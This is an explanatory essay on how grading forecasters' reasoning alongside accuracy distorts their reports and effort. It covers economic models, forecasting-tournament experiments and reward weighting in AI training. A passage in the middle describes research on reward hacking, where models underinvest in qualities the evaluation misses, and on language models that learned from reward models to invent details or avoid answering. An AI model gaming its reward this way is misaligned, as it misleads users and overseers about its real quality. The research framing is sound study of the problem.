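A forecaster who knows that a judge will grade the reasoning can sometimes earn a higher reward by making a worse forecast. The forecaster might report a probability the judge will like, or spend time on the write-up that would have been better spent on research. Short calculations show the size of each effect and how it depends on the weight w.

### A judge with a view of the answer

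Suppose a judge thinks the probability of an event is m and marks forecasts down the further they are from m. Leaving out constants, the reward is

−w(q − y)² − (1 − w)k(q − m)²

where q is the reported probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and k is how harshly the judge marks disagreement. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the report with the highest expected reward is

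q = (wp + (1 − w)km) / (w + (1 − w)k).

The best report is a weighted average of the forecaster's belief and the judge's. If the forecaster believes 80%, the judge believes 50% and k is 1, the best report is 65% at w = 0.5 and 74% at w = 0.8. With a milder judge (k = 0.2), the best reports at the same weights are 75% and 79%. At w = 0.5 and k = 1, saying 65% instead of 80% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18, but the better grade more than makes up for it.

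With squared penalties, a forecaster can choose the best report without knowing m exactly, because only the average of the views the judge might hold affects it. Forecasters who all expect a judge near 50% will shift their reports toward 50%. If they move half the distance, beliefs of 70%, 80% and 90% become reports of 60%, 65% and 70%. Averaging forecasts usually cancels some of their errors, but it can't cancel a shift they all share, so the average report is 65% instead of 80%.

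The same problem arises in firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that subjective evaluation gives workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who wants an employee to estimate a number. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rough estimate, so the employee gains by finding out what the boss thinks. This is the case of w = 0, where the formula gives q = m. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have no reason to hide what they think.

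### A judge who likes confidence

A judge might instead add a bonus of cq, which grows with the stated probability. The best report is then

q = p + (1 − w)c/(2w)

up to a maximum of 100%. With c = 0.1, someone who believes 80% should report 81% at w = 0.8, 85% at w = 0.5 and 100% at w = 0.2.

Some judges may give higher grades to reports further from 50%, in either direction. With the same c, and w = 0.5, the best report is then 5 percentage points further from 50% than the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who thought the chances were exactly even would report either 45% or 55%, and nobody would report anything in between.

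Hiding the probability from the judge makes p the best report again, but the forecaster can still submit an honest 80% with a misleading rationale written to please a judge who favours 50%.

Checking that the rationale fits the probability need not distort the forecast by itself. If the text implies a probability t and the judge deducts marks for the gap between t and the reported probability q, a forecaster who sets both to their actual belief p loses no marks. But if the judge also prefers text that implies some other probability, the check gives the forecaster a reason to move q towards it.

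### A judge of who is well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) argue in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that even a judge with no opinion about the answer can distort reports. They study forecasters who want to convince clients that their private information is good. The clients judge this by comparing each forecast with what happened.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's private analysis gives 4%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. A client who assumes the forecast is honest can infer that the private analysis gave 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so the private analysis will probably look a point too high. Reporting 2.5% would lead the client to infer a private analysis of 3%, which the forecaster expects to be right.

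Clients who understand this incentive will stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts then become less precise, although they are no longer biased towards the shared expectation. Forecasters can credibly show whether their information points up or down, but not how far.

Contests instead give forecasters a reason to depart from the common view, because anyone who repeats it and is right has to share the prize with many others. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives in one model. The table applies the model's formula to the growth example, assuming that the shared expectation and the private analysis each have errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

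| Weight on reputation | Weight on private analysis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 3.24% |
| 20% | 50% | 3.00% |
| 33% | 37% | 2.73% |
| Just under 50% | Almost 0% | About 2% |

Only a reputation weight of 20% gives the honest forecast. If both standard deviations were half a percentage point, the weight that gives an honest forecast would be 50%. An organiser therefore can't choose one weight that makes the two motives cancel on every question. These weights aren't directly comparable to w, because the model multiplies the two payoffs instead of adding them. The model also assumes a very large number of contestants.

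### Prizes for the top ranks

Paying only the best scorer gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even without a judge. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The prize depends only on ranking, so the forecaster has a reason to report 95% even though it worsens their expected Brier score.

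The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

A reward that combines a proper score with a prize for beating a rival can still lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) find that forecasters who care about both should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

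Sharing a fixed prize fund in proportion to scores also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, because the total of everyone's scores depends on the outcome. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has an 80% chance of happening, and their outcome scores are 1 minus the Brier score. If one reports 80%, the other gets the largest expected share by reporting about 70%. Both score low if the event doesn't happen, so a small advantage in score then earns a larger share of the fund than it would if the event happened.

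Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty the single best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. That chance rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

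However, a lottery for a single question picks its winner almost at random. With many questions, the organisers can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize as the number of questions grows. Honesty is still the best strategy if forecasters believe that the questions' outcomes are independent.

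*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary contest can reward dishonest reports when one forecaster is far ahead, although many people have assumed that having enough questions makes such contests roughly honest. In the paper's example, the leader knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. An honest leader beats them if the likelier result occurs in more than 70% of the events, but reporting 70% and 30% instead lowers that threshold to 60%.

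This raises the leader's chance of winning only slightly, from about 99.9% to almost 100% with 32 events. But someone who cares only about winning would still move every forecast by 20 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and are uncertain enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes.

### Time for research and time for writing

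A reasoning grade can lower accuracy without distorting any probability, because writing takes time. Suppose a forecaster spends a share e of the available time on research and the rest on the rationale. Each activity has diminishing returns, with O = √e and J = √(1 − e). The share of time that gives the highest reward is

e = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

| w | Time on research | O | J |
|---|---|---|---|
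| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In this example, a small weight on the grade leads the forecaster to write a fair amount of explanation with little loss of accuracy, because the last hours of research add so little. Without diminishing returns, the forecaster would spend all the time on whichever activity had the larger weight. The example also assumes that writing doesn't help research. If explaining a forecast exposes mistakes in it, the loss of accuracy will be smaller, and accuracy might even improve.

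The stated weight can be misleading if an hour of work raises one score much more than the other. Moving a forecast from 60% to a true probability of 70% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01, while a tidier rationale might gain a full mark out of ten. If spending all the time on research would raise O by 0.1, and spending it all on writing would raise J by 0.5, the forecaster should spend only 39% of the time on research even at w = 0.8.

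Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the general theory of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several parts, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

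In their model, an employer pays for noisy measures of performance, and the worker dislikes risk. If the tasks don't affect one another, the best rate of pay for a task is

B / (1 + rCσ²)

where B is the benefit of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. With B and rC both equal to 1, the best rate is 0.5 if the variance is 1 and 0.25 if it is 3.

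When tasks compete for the same time, the best rate for one also depends on how well the employer can measure the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be best even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In their example, an employer can measure a home contractor's speed but not their attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, any bonus for speed does more harm than good, because the contractor will spend all their time on speed. This assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind which task it is.

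In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the theory to AI training and prove that a model with limited resources will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. Suppose two qualities matter equally, both have square-root returns, and the evaluation covers only one. If the model's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on what its developers want, it will put 80% of its effort into the covered quality and 20% into the other, although an even split would be best.

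Wang and Huang call their assumptions minimal, but they also assume that effort on one quality does not improve the others, which is doubtful when the qualities are reasoning and accuracy.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* how strongly the choice of what to reward can matter. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with two reward models that were equally accurate on a fixed test. Neither reward model checked facts. One favoured confident, specific claims, and the other favoured displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers then asked ordinary factual questions and questions about books, laws and towns that didn't exist. Each cell gives the Qwen model's result first.

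| Training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Didn't answer factual questions | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83%, 95% | 10%, 21% | 41%, 35% |
| Reward for confident specifics | 97%, 100% | 10%, 10% | 35%, 30% |
| Reward for displays of diligence | 17%, 30% | 67%, 98% | 21%, 2% |

Both models often invented details before this training, so the reward for confident specifics strengthened an existing habit. The reward for diligence caused a much bigger change, and the Llama model almost stopped answering. Agreement with users' wrong suggestions, which neither reward model favoured, barely changed. The reward included no outcome score, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped.

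### When a subjective grade helps

Subjective judgment can also correct the faults of an objective measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies how firms combine the two. Their 1993 working paper describes the American retailer Sears, which paid car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and whose mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, workers earned piece rates for output, but about half their pay in a typical year came from a bonus for qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

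Their model gives a rule for combining the two kinds of pay. Let b be the subjective bonus, where b = 1 would produce the ideal amount of effort by itself. Let V be how much the objective measure distorts effort. The best objective bonus is

(1 − b) / (1 + V).

At V = 1, the objective bonus should be 0.5 if there is no subjective bonus, and 0.2 if the subjective bonus, b, is 0.6. The subjective bonus can't always be as large as the firm would like, because no court can enforce it. Workers have to trust the firm to pay, and a firm with a good enough objective measure has less to lose by not paying.

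This argument supports a reasoning grade more strongly for maths problems than for forecasting. The basic model assumes that the supervisor sees the worker's true contribution and that the worker can't fool the supervisor. A grade could play the supervisor's role for maths problems, where checking only the answer misses shortcuts. In forecasting, a proper score is noisy but doesn't reward dishonest probabilities, while the judge who grades the reasoning may reward them. The grade is then more likely to cause distortion than to correct it.

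### The best weight if nobody games the grade

Suppose an organiser only wants to measure how good a forecaster is, and nobody changes their behaviour because of the reward. If the outcome score and the grade are both unbiased measures of the same quality, with independent errors, the most accurate blend weights each by the inverse of its error variance. The weight on the outcome is

w = (judge's error variance) / (outcome error variance + judge's error variance).

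If the typical error in an outcome score is three times the judge's, its variance is nine times as large, so the outcome should get a weight of 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, after one question. Averaging over n questions divides the outcome variance by n, so the weight becomes n/(n + 9), or about 92% after 100 questions.

That calculation assumes the judge's error doesn't shrink as well. This holds if the judge grades the forecaster only once, or makes the same mistake about that forecaster every time. If the judge grades every rationale and makes an independent error each time, both variances shrink together and the weight stays at 10%. The last column shows a case in between, where half of the judge's error variance is permanent and half is new each time.

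| Questions | Judge's error is permanent | Judge's error is new each time | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 36 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 100 | 92% | 10% | 85% |

The figures are weights on the outcome score. Judges share preferences, such as a liking for long rationales, so it is unrealistic to assume that all of the error is new each time. The formula also requires both scores to be on the same scale, so that a one-point difference means the same difference in quality on each. It also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which is not true when the judge knows the outcome.

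### Why gaming lowers the weight on the grade

The best weight for measuring forecasters isn't necessarily the best weight for paying them. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study decisions based on data that people can manipulate. The more a decision depends on the data, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. Frankel and Kartik show that the decision-maker should commit to relying on the data less than would otherwise seem best.

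If every forecaster gamed the grade equally, the grades would rise together and the ranking wouldn't change. But some forecasters are more willing or better able to game it than others. Suppose these differences are unrelated to skill and add an error with a standard deviation of 2(1 − w) to the grade, in units where the judge's own error is 1. After one question, the outcome error is still 3. The organiser could respond in three ways.

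| How the organiser sets the weight | Weight on the grade | Error variance of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 90% | 3.52 |
| Allows for the noise that gaming adds, but treats it as fixed | 74% | 2.35 |
| Also allows for how the weight affects gaming | 66% | 2.23 |

At 74%, the grade has the right weight for the current amount of gaming. But reducing the weight further would also reduce the gaming, which makes 66% slightly better. The organiser has to commit to 66% in advance, because they will be tempted to rely on the grades more once the grades are in. If better forecasters were also better at gaming, the grades would stay more informative and the reduction could be smaller.

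If the judge's own error is permanent, gaming makes little difference to the best weight on the grade after 100 questions, lowering it from only 8.3% to 7.9%. These figures reflect measurement alone, but a higher weight on the grade also distorts probabilities and reduces research time.

Audits can reduce gaming without lowering the graded term's weight. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced some of the reward model's scores with those of stronger reward models and penalized responses whose original score was far too high. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, even when the expected penalty was the same. When the share of audited responses rose from 2% to 20%, independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often.

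## Forecasting tournaments that scored both reasoning and accuracy

The models of reporting and effort suggest that grading reasoning can make forecasts worse. The closest thing to a direct test was in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, when researchers randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be scored on accuracy, on their reasoning process, or on an equal blend of both. Forecasters scored only on process were less accurate. Those scored on the blend were individually about as accurate as those scored only on accuracy, and readers changed their own forecasts more often after reading their rationales.

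The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also rewarded both reasoning and accuracy, on questions that extend as far as 2100. It had no comparison group, so it provides much weaker evidence about the effects of the rewards.

### Three ways to score the same tournament

The Good Judgment experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Forecasters could answer 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015, and could revise their probabilities until each question resolved. About a third of the forecasters worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of 13. Working in a team did not significantly change the effect of the scoring, so the results combine both groups.

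All the forecasters first took a 90-minute course on the project's guidelines, such as adjusting forecasts as news arrives and finding out what the main political actors want and can do. The researchers then told the accuracy group to forecast as accurately as possible by any method. They told the process group that it would be scored only on the quality of its forecasting process, so bad luck on a question couldn't hurt its scores. The hybrid group's scores gave equal weight to process and accuracy. In the formula for a blended reward, the weight on accuracy, w, was 1 for the accuracy group, 0.5 for the hybrid group and 0 for the process group.

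The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on forecasters' behaviour. The researchers searched the previous three years of data for behaviours that correlated with accuracy. For people working alone, they chose four measures and weighted them equally: the number of forecasts per question, links per rationale, clicks on news stories within the platform, and rationales the forecaster marked as "key comments". Team members could also earn points for contributions such as replies to teammates. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which behaviours it counted, so they had little chance to earn points by doing things like clicking on stories they didn't read.

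The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the key comments were and how well they applied the course. These raters had also taken the course but weren't competing with the writers. They gave 105,216 ratings to 9,812 comments, and the researchers adjusted for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient.

The two halves could conflict. A feedback letter advised forecasters to mark only their best comments as key, because quality would matter more than quantity, but the behaviour half gave points for marking more comments as key.

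The groups also received different feedback. The accuracy group got Brier scores whenever its questions resolved, about three times a month. The process group got monthly process scores and examples of good rationales, but it got ratings of its own rationales only after the first three months. It learned how questions resolved but didn't get a breakdown of its Brier scores until the season ended. The hybrid group received both kinds of score.

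### How the scoring affected accuracy

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts every day and scored that average as the group's crowd forecast. They used the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Scored on | Crowd's Brier score | Individuals' Brier scores, compared with the accuracy group | Share of readings that led to an updated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | – | 8.2% |
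| Both equally | 0.297 | No detectable difference | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 0.018 worse | 10.6% |

The process crowd was significantly less accurate than both of the other crowds. It trailed the accuracy crowd by 0.053, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. The gap between individuals was even smaller and only just significant.

The crowds may have differed more than the individuals because the process forecasters disagreed with one another less. When a crowd forecast is a simple average, its Brier score equals its members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps more when the forecasts are more spread out. If the crowd and individual analyses had covered exactly the same forecasts, the larger gap between crowds would mean that the process group's forecasts varied less. The analyses didn't fully match, so this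 is only suggestive, but people who all follow the same guidelines could easily make the same mistakes.

The hybrid crowd also scored 0.020 worse than the accuracy crowd, even though its members were about as accurate individually. A blended reward is therefore a bigger concern for an organiser who plans to average the forecasts than for one who only wants to identify good forecasters.

Individuals in the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on questions from early in the season, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group kept pace with the accuracy group throughout. The accuracy crowd's lead also grew between a question's opening and its close, by about 0.04 over the process crowd and 0.03 over the hybrid crowd. These estimates are less certain than they look because they treat each day's crowd forecast as separate evidence, even though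 it is usually close to the previous day's.

When the researchers measured errors by absolute distance instead of the Brier score, the accuracy crowd's lead over the hybrid crowd also grew over the season. But absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule, so the Brier results are better evidence.

The process group had no reward for accuracy, but it also lacked the regular Brier scores that could have helped it improve, so it is hard to tell how much of its disadvantage came from its incentives. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving all participants accuracy scores and rewarding only some of them for accuracy.

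Dropouts could also have affected the comparison, since about 85% of the accuracy group stayed in the experiment, compared with 81% of the hybrid group and 80% of the process group. In addition, a sample feedback letter in the study's supplement, labelled as the one for process forecasters, says they will be judged on accuracy. This is probably a copying error, but if the process group did receive that wording, its members may have tried harder to be accurate than the researchers intended, and purer process scoring could have done worse.

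### Rationales that changed other people's forecasts

Raters could revise their own forecasts after reading a rationale and credit the rationale for the change. In the study's example, a forecaster gave a 15% chance that anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria by the end of February 2015. The rationale listed military, financial and political obstacles, including an estimated cost of $1 billion a month. A reader rated the rationale 4 out of 5 and lowered their own forecast from 30% to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the reader's Brier score improved from 0.18 to 0.045.

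Rationales from the process and hybrid groups led readers to update their forecasts significantly more often (106 and 99 updates per 1,000 readings) than those from the accuracy group (82 per 1,000). About 85% of updates made the reader's forecast more accurate. Forecasts tend to improve as a question nears its close, so some of these forecasts would probably have improved anyway.

The average gain in accuracy per update did not differ between groups. This is fairly reassuring, because if rewarding rationales for being useful to readers had taught forecasters to write persuasive but misleading ones, their readers should have gained less from each update. However, these readers had taken the same forecasting course as the writers, and a less well-trained audience might be easier to mislead.

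Process and hybrid forecasters also got higher ratings, but only by about 0.15 points on the five-point scale. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of guidelines the writers reported using. Scoring the process had apparently led people to write more and apply what the course taught more often. Because raters favored longer comments, it is hard to say how much better the reasoning was.

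The blend therefore achieved most of the process group's gain in persuasiveness without measurably reducing individual accuracy. This is roughly what the effort model predicts when people have some time to spare and the last hours of research add little.

### The control group and the untested weights

The researchers also compared accuracy scoring with no accountability. The unaccountable crowd's Brier score was 0.411, much worse than any of the three main groups. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not assign forecasters to this control group at random. Its members came from a separate pool, recruited through media coverage with fewer entry requirements. They also used a separate platform and received no training or feedback.

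Lack of training probably explains little of the difference, because an accuracy-scored group without training reached 0.269, about the same as the trained group's 0.277. Recruitment and feedback could explain more. The researchers estimated that scoring accuracy was about twice as effective as scoring process, relative to no accountability. That estimate depends on the unmatched control group, so it deserves much less confidence than the comparison of the three randomised groups.

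The training result also affects how to interpret the process score, which partly rewarded forecasters for applying what the course taught. The training had improved accuracy in earlier seasons, but if it did little in this one, forecasters were earning points for following advice that wasn't helping them much. A process score with better guidelines, or with faster and more detailed feedback, might have worked better.

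The experiment tested only this process score and one blend. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, had discussed a blend for intelligence agencies in which the weights would change with the task. They warned that scoring analysts on accuracy could encourage them to take on easy predictions or reclassify errors as "almost right", while scoring them on process could lead them to spend their effort looking rigorous. The Good Judgment researchers kept the weights equal all year, so nobody knows whether an 80% weight on accuracy would have preserved the gain in persuasiveness and closed the small gap between the crowds.

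### Why laboratory experiments had favoured process

Earlier experiments had mostly found the opposite. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who expected to explain how they reached a decision did better than people who expected to answer for its results. Those who expected to explain their decisions searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One proposed reason is that accountability for results puts people under more stress but gives them no guidance on how to do better.

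Patil and colleagues point out that most of these experiments did not tell participants what the evaluator considered good reasoning, so the safest response was to think carefully and consider several points of view. In a real organisation, people usually know which methods their managers approve of and can conform to them. The Good Judgment process group was closer to this, since it knew the guidelines and saw examples of highly rated rationales. The laboratory studies may also have differed in how valued they made each group feel. People accountable for process typically expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that someone values their opinion, while people accountable for results often only received a bonus.

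The effect of process accountability also depends on the type of task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability improved judgments on relatively simple tasks, where analysing the cues one by one works well, but not on more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no effect on either outcome.

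The 2022 meta-analysis *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants. It found no significant overall difference between accountability for results and accountability for process. Accountability for results did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while accountability for process did better by 0.96 standard deviations in the three with simple tasks.

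That pattern is less reliable than it looks. Even within the complex and simple groups, results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The Good Judgment experiment was one of the nine and supplied 422 of the participants, so the meta-analysis doesn't independently confirm its result. The table of experiments also lists group sizes of 207 and 215 for both the forecasting tournament and an unrelated computer simulation, which suggests an error.

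The Good Judgment researchers attribute the disagreement to how stable the task is and how long people have to learn. If a task has a fixed best method and the guidelines describe it, scoring people on whether they follow it removes luck from their scores and loses little. In a geopolitical tournament, the best method varies from question to question, and guidelines leave out much of what a forecaster needs to know. For example, forecasters might learn from a run of poor scores that governments tend to announce decisions later than promised. Such lessons take months to learn, but most laboratory experiments lasted a single session.

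The widening gap between the accuracy and process groups fits this explanation. But the researchers had also expected process scoring to have an early advantage, and individuals in the process group did no better than those in the accuracy group even on the early questions. The experiment also didn't vary the stability of the task, so it can't show that stability mattered. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation based on a series of studies, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse. The benefit of scoring accuracy may therefore be limited to tasks like the tournament's, which are uncertain but give people enough feedback to learn from.

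### Reciprocal scoring

That kind of learning is impossible when a question won't resolve for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. An organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters learn their scores as soon as both groups have finished, even if the question is about the year 2100.

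Reciprocal scoring deliberately rewards people for guessing others' opinions, as in the "yes men" problem, but it is meant for groups whose opinions are worth guessing. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report its best estimate, the best way to predict that estimate is to research the question too.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on a stable answer with or without careful research. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that 500 million becomes the only stable answer if Bob and Charlie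 know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and believe that such modelling leads everyone to that number. Both assumptions are demanding, since careful forecasters often disagree about long-run risks.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person's chance is only 1%, they all miss it about 60% of the time. So even with large teams, forecasters have reason to leave out their most unusual knowledge, which may be what a sponsor hopes to learn.

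Karger and colleagues suggest a contest within each team for the best rationale to discourage laziness, with outside judges grading creativity, logic and factual accuracy. This would add a reasoning grade to a reward that already depends on other people's opinions, so neither part would depend on a real outcome.

In a randomised experiment on questions that could be resolved, forecasters using reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those rewarded with a proper score. Both groups were more accurate than a control group that wasn't accountable for either. In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and used the answers to rank the policies. An ordinary accuracy score was impossible because nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy.

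The randomised result is encouraging, but it came from questions whose answers the researchers could check, so it doesn't show that one group's median is a good substitute for the truth about the next century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and real outcomes the "gold standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They recommend attaching a reciprocal question to every question that will take years to resolve, so that forecasters get quick feedback and researchers can eventually compare the two scores.

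### Paying for persuasion about distant risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They worked first alone and then in teams, revising their forecasts and rationales over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the aim as rewarding both accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

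The recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on "engagement and accuracy". It did not specify how the money would be divided between accuracy and persuasion. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the incentives were for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing other participants' forecasts. The tournament mostly relied on participants to give their honest views about extinction itself.

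Paying for persuasion is easier to justify when someone can check whether it made people's forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment researchers could check this within months. For a question about 2100, a reciprocal score, which rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts, may not be an independent check. Participants who persuade the people whose forecasts they are predicting may raise both their persuasion and reciprocal scores, even if their argument is wrong.

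Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

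The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. This could mean that better forecasters see less danger. But people often assume that others think as they do, so those whose own views are close to the median forecast can predict it more easily. A reciprocal score would then favour people with typical views, whether or not those views were right.

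Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggest more practical reasons for the lack of movement. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, but many of the others' notes seemed hastily written. Replies often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the details. Another wanted to discuss disagreements on calls instead of in comment threads. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

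Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the payments for persuasion failed. Without the payments, participants might have changed their minds even less, or they might have written more candidly because they weren't trying to win people over. A randomised version could pay some teams for accuracy alone and others for accuracy and persuasion, then compare their forecasts and the effect of their rationales on new readers.

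### Accuracy after three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

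Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
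| AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

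Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But this gap doesn't measure the effect of the rewards, because the participants were also more skilled or knowledgeable and spent months on the questions.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the assumption that the trend would continue. On these questions, months of argument gave participants no measurable advantage over extrapolating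 the trend, though good arguments may still have helped them understand the risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants with better short-run accuracy gave different estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so a sponsor can't yet use the accuracy scores to decide which side's arguments about those risks deserve more trust.

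## Choosing the weights in reinforcement learning

The outcome score's effective weight in training depends on both the stated weight w and how much the scores vary, which changes as a model improves. Developers also have to decide whether to change w during training. In one experiment, a model did best with most of the weight on its reasoning steps. In another, a much smaller weight on graded steps led a model to run out of budget before finishing in 44% of its attempts.

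### Weight times spread

A component's effective weight is roughly its stated weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. If a share p of answers are right, a correctness score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.3 when 90% are, and 0.1 when 99% are. The table shows each component's effective weight at w = 0.5, assuming the judge's grades always have a standard deviation of 0.1.

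| Answers that are right | Pull of the outcome score | Pull of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
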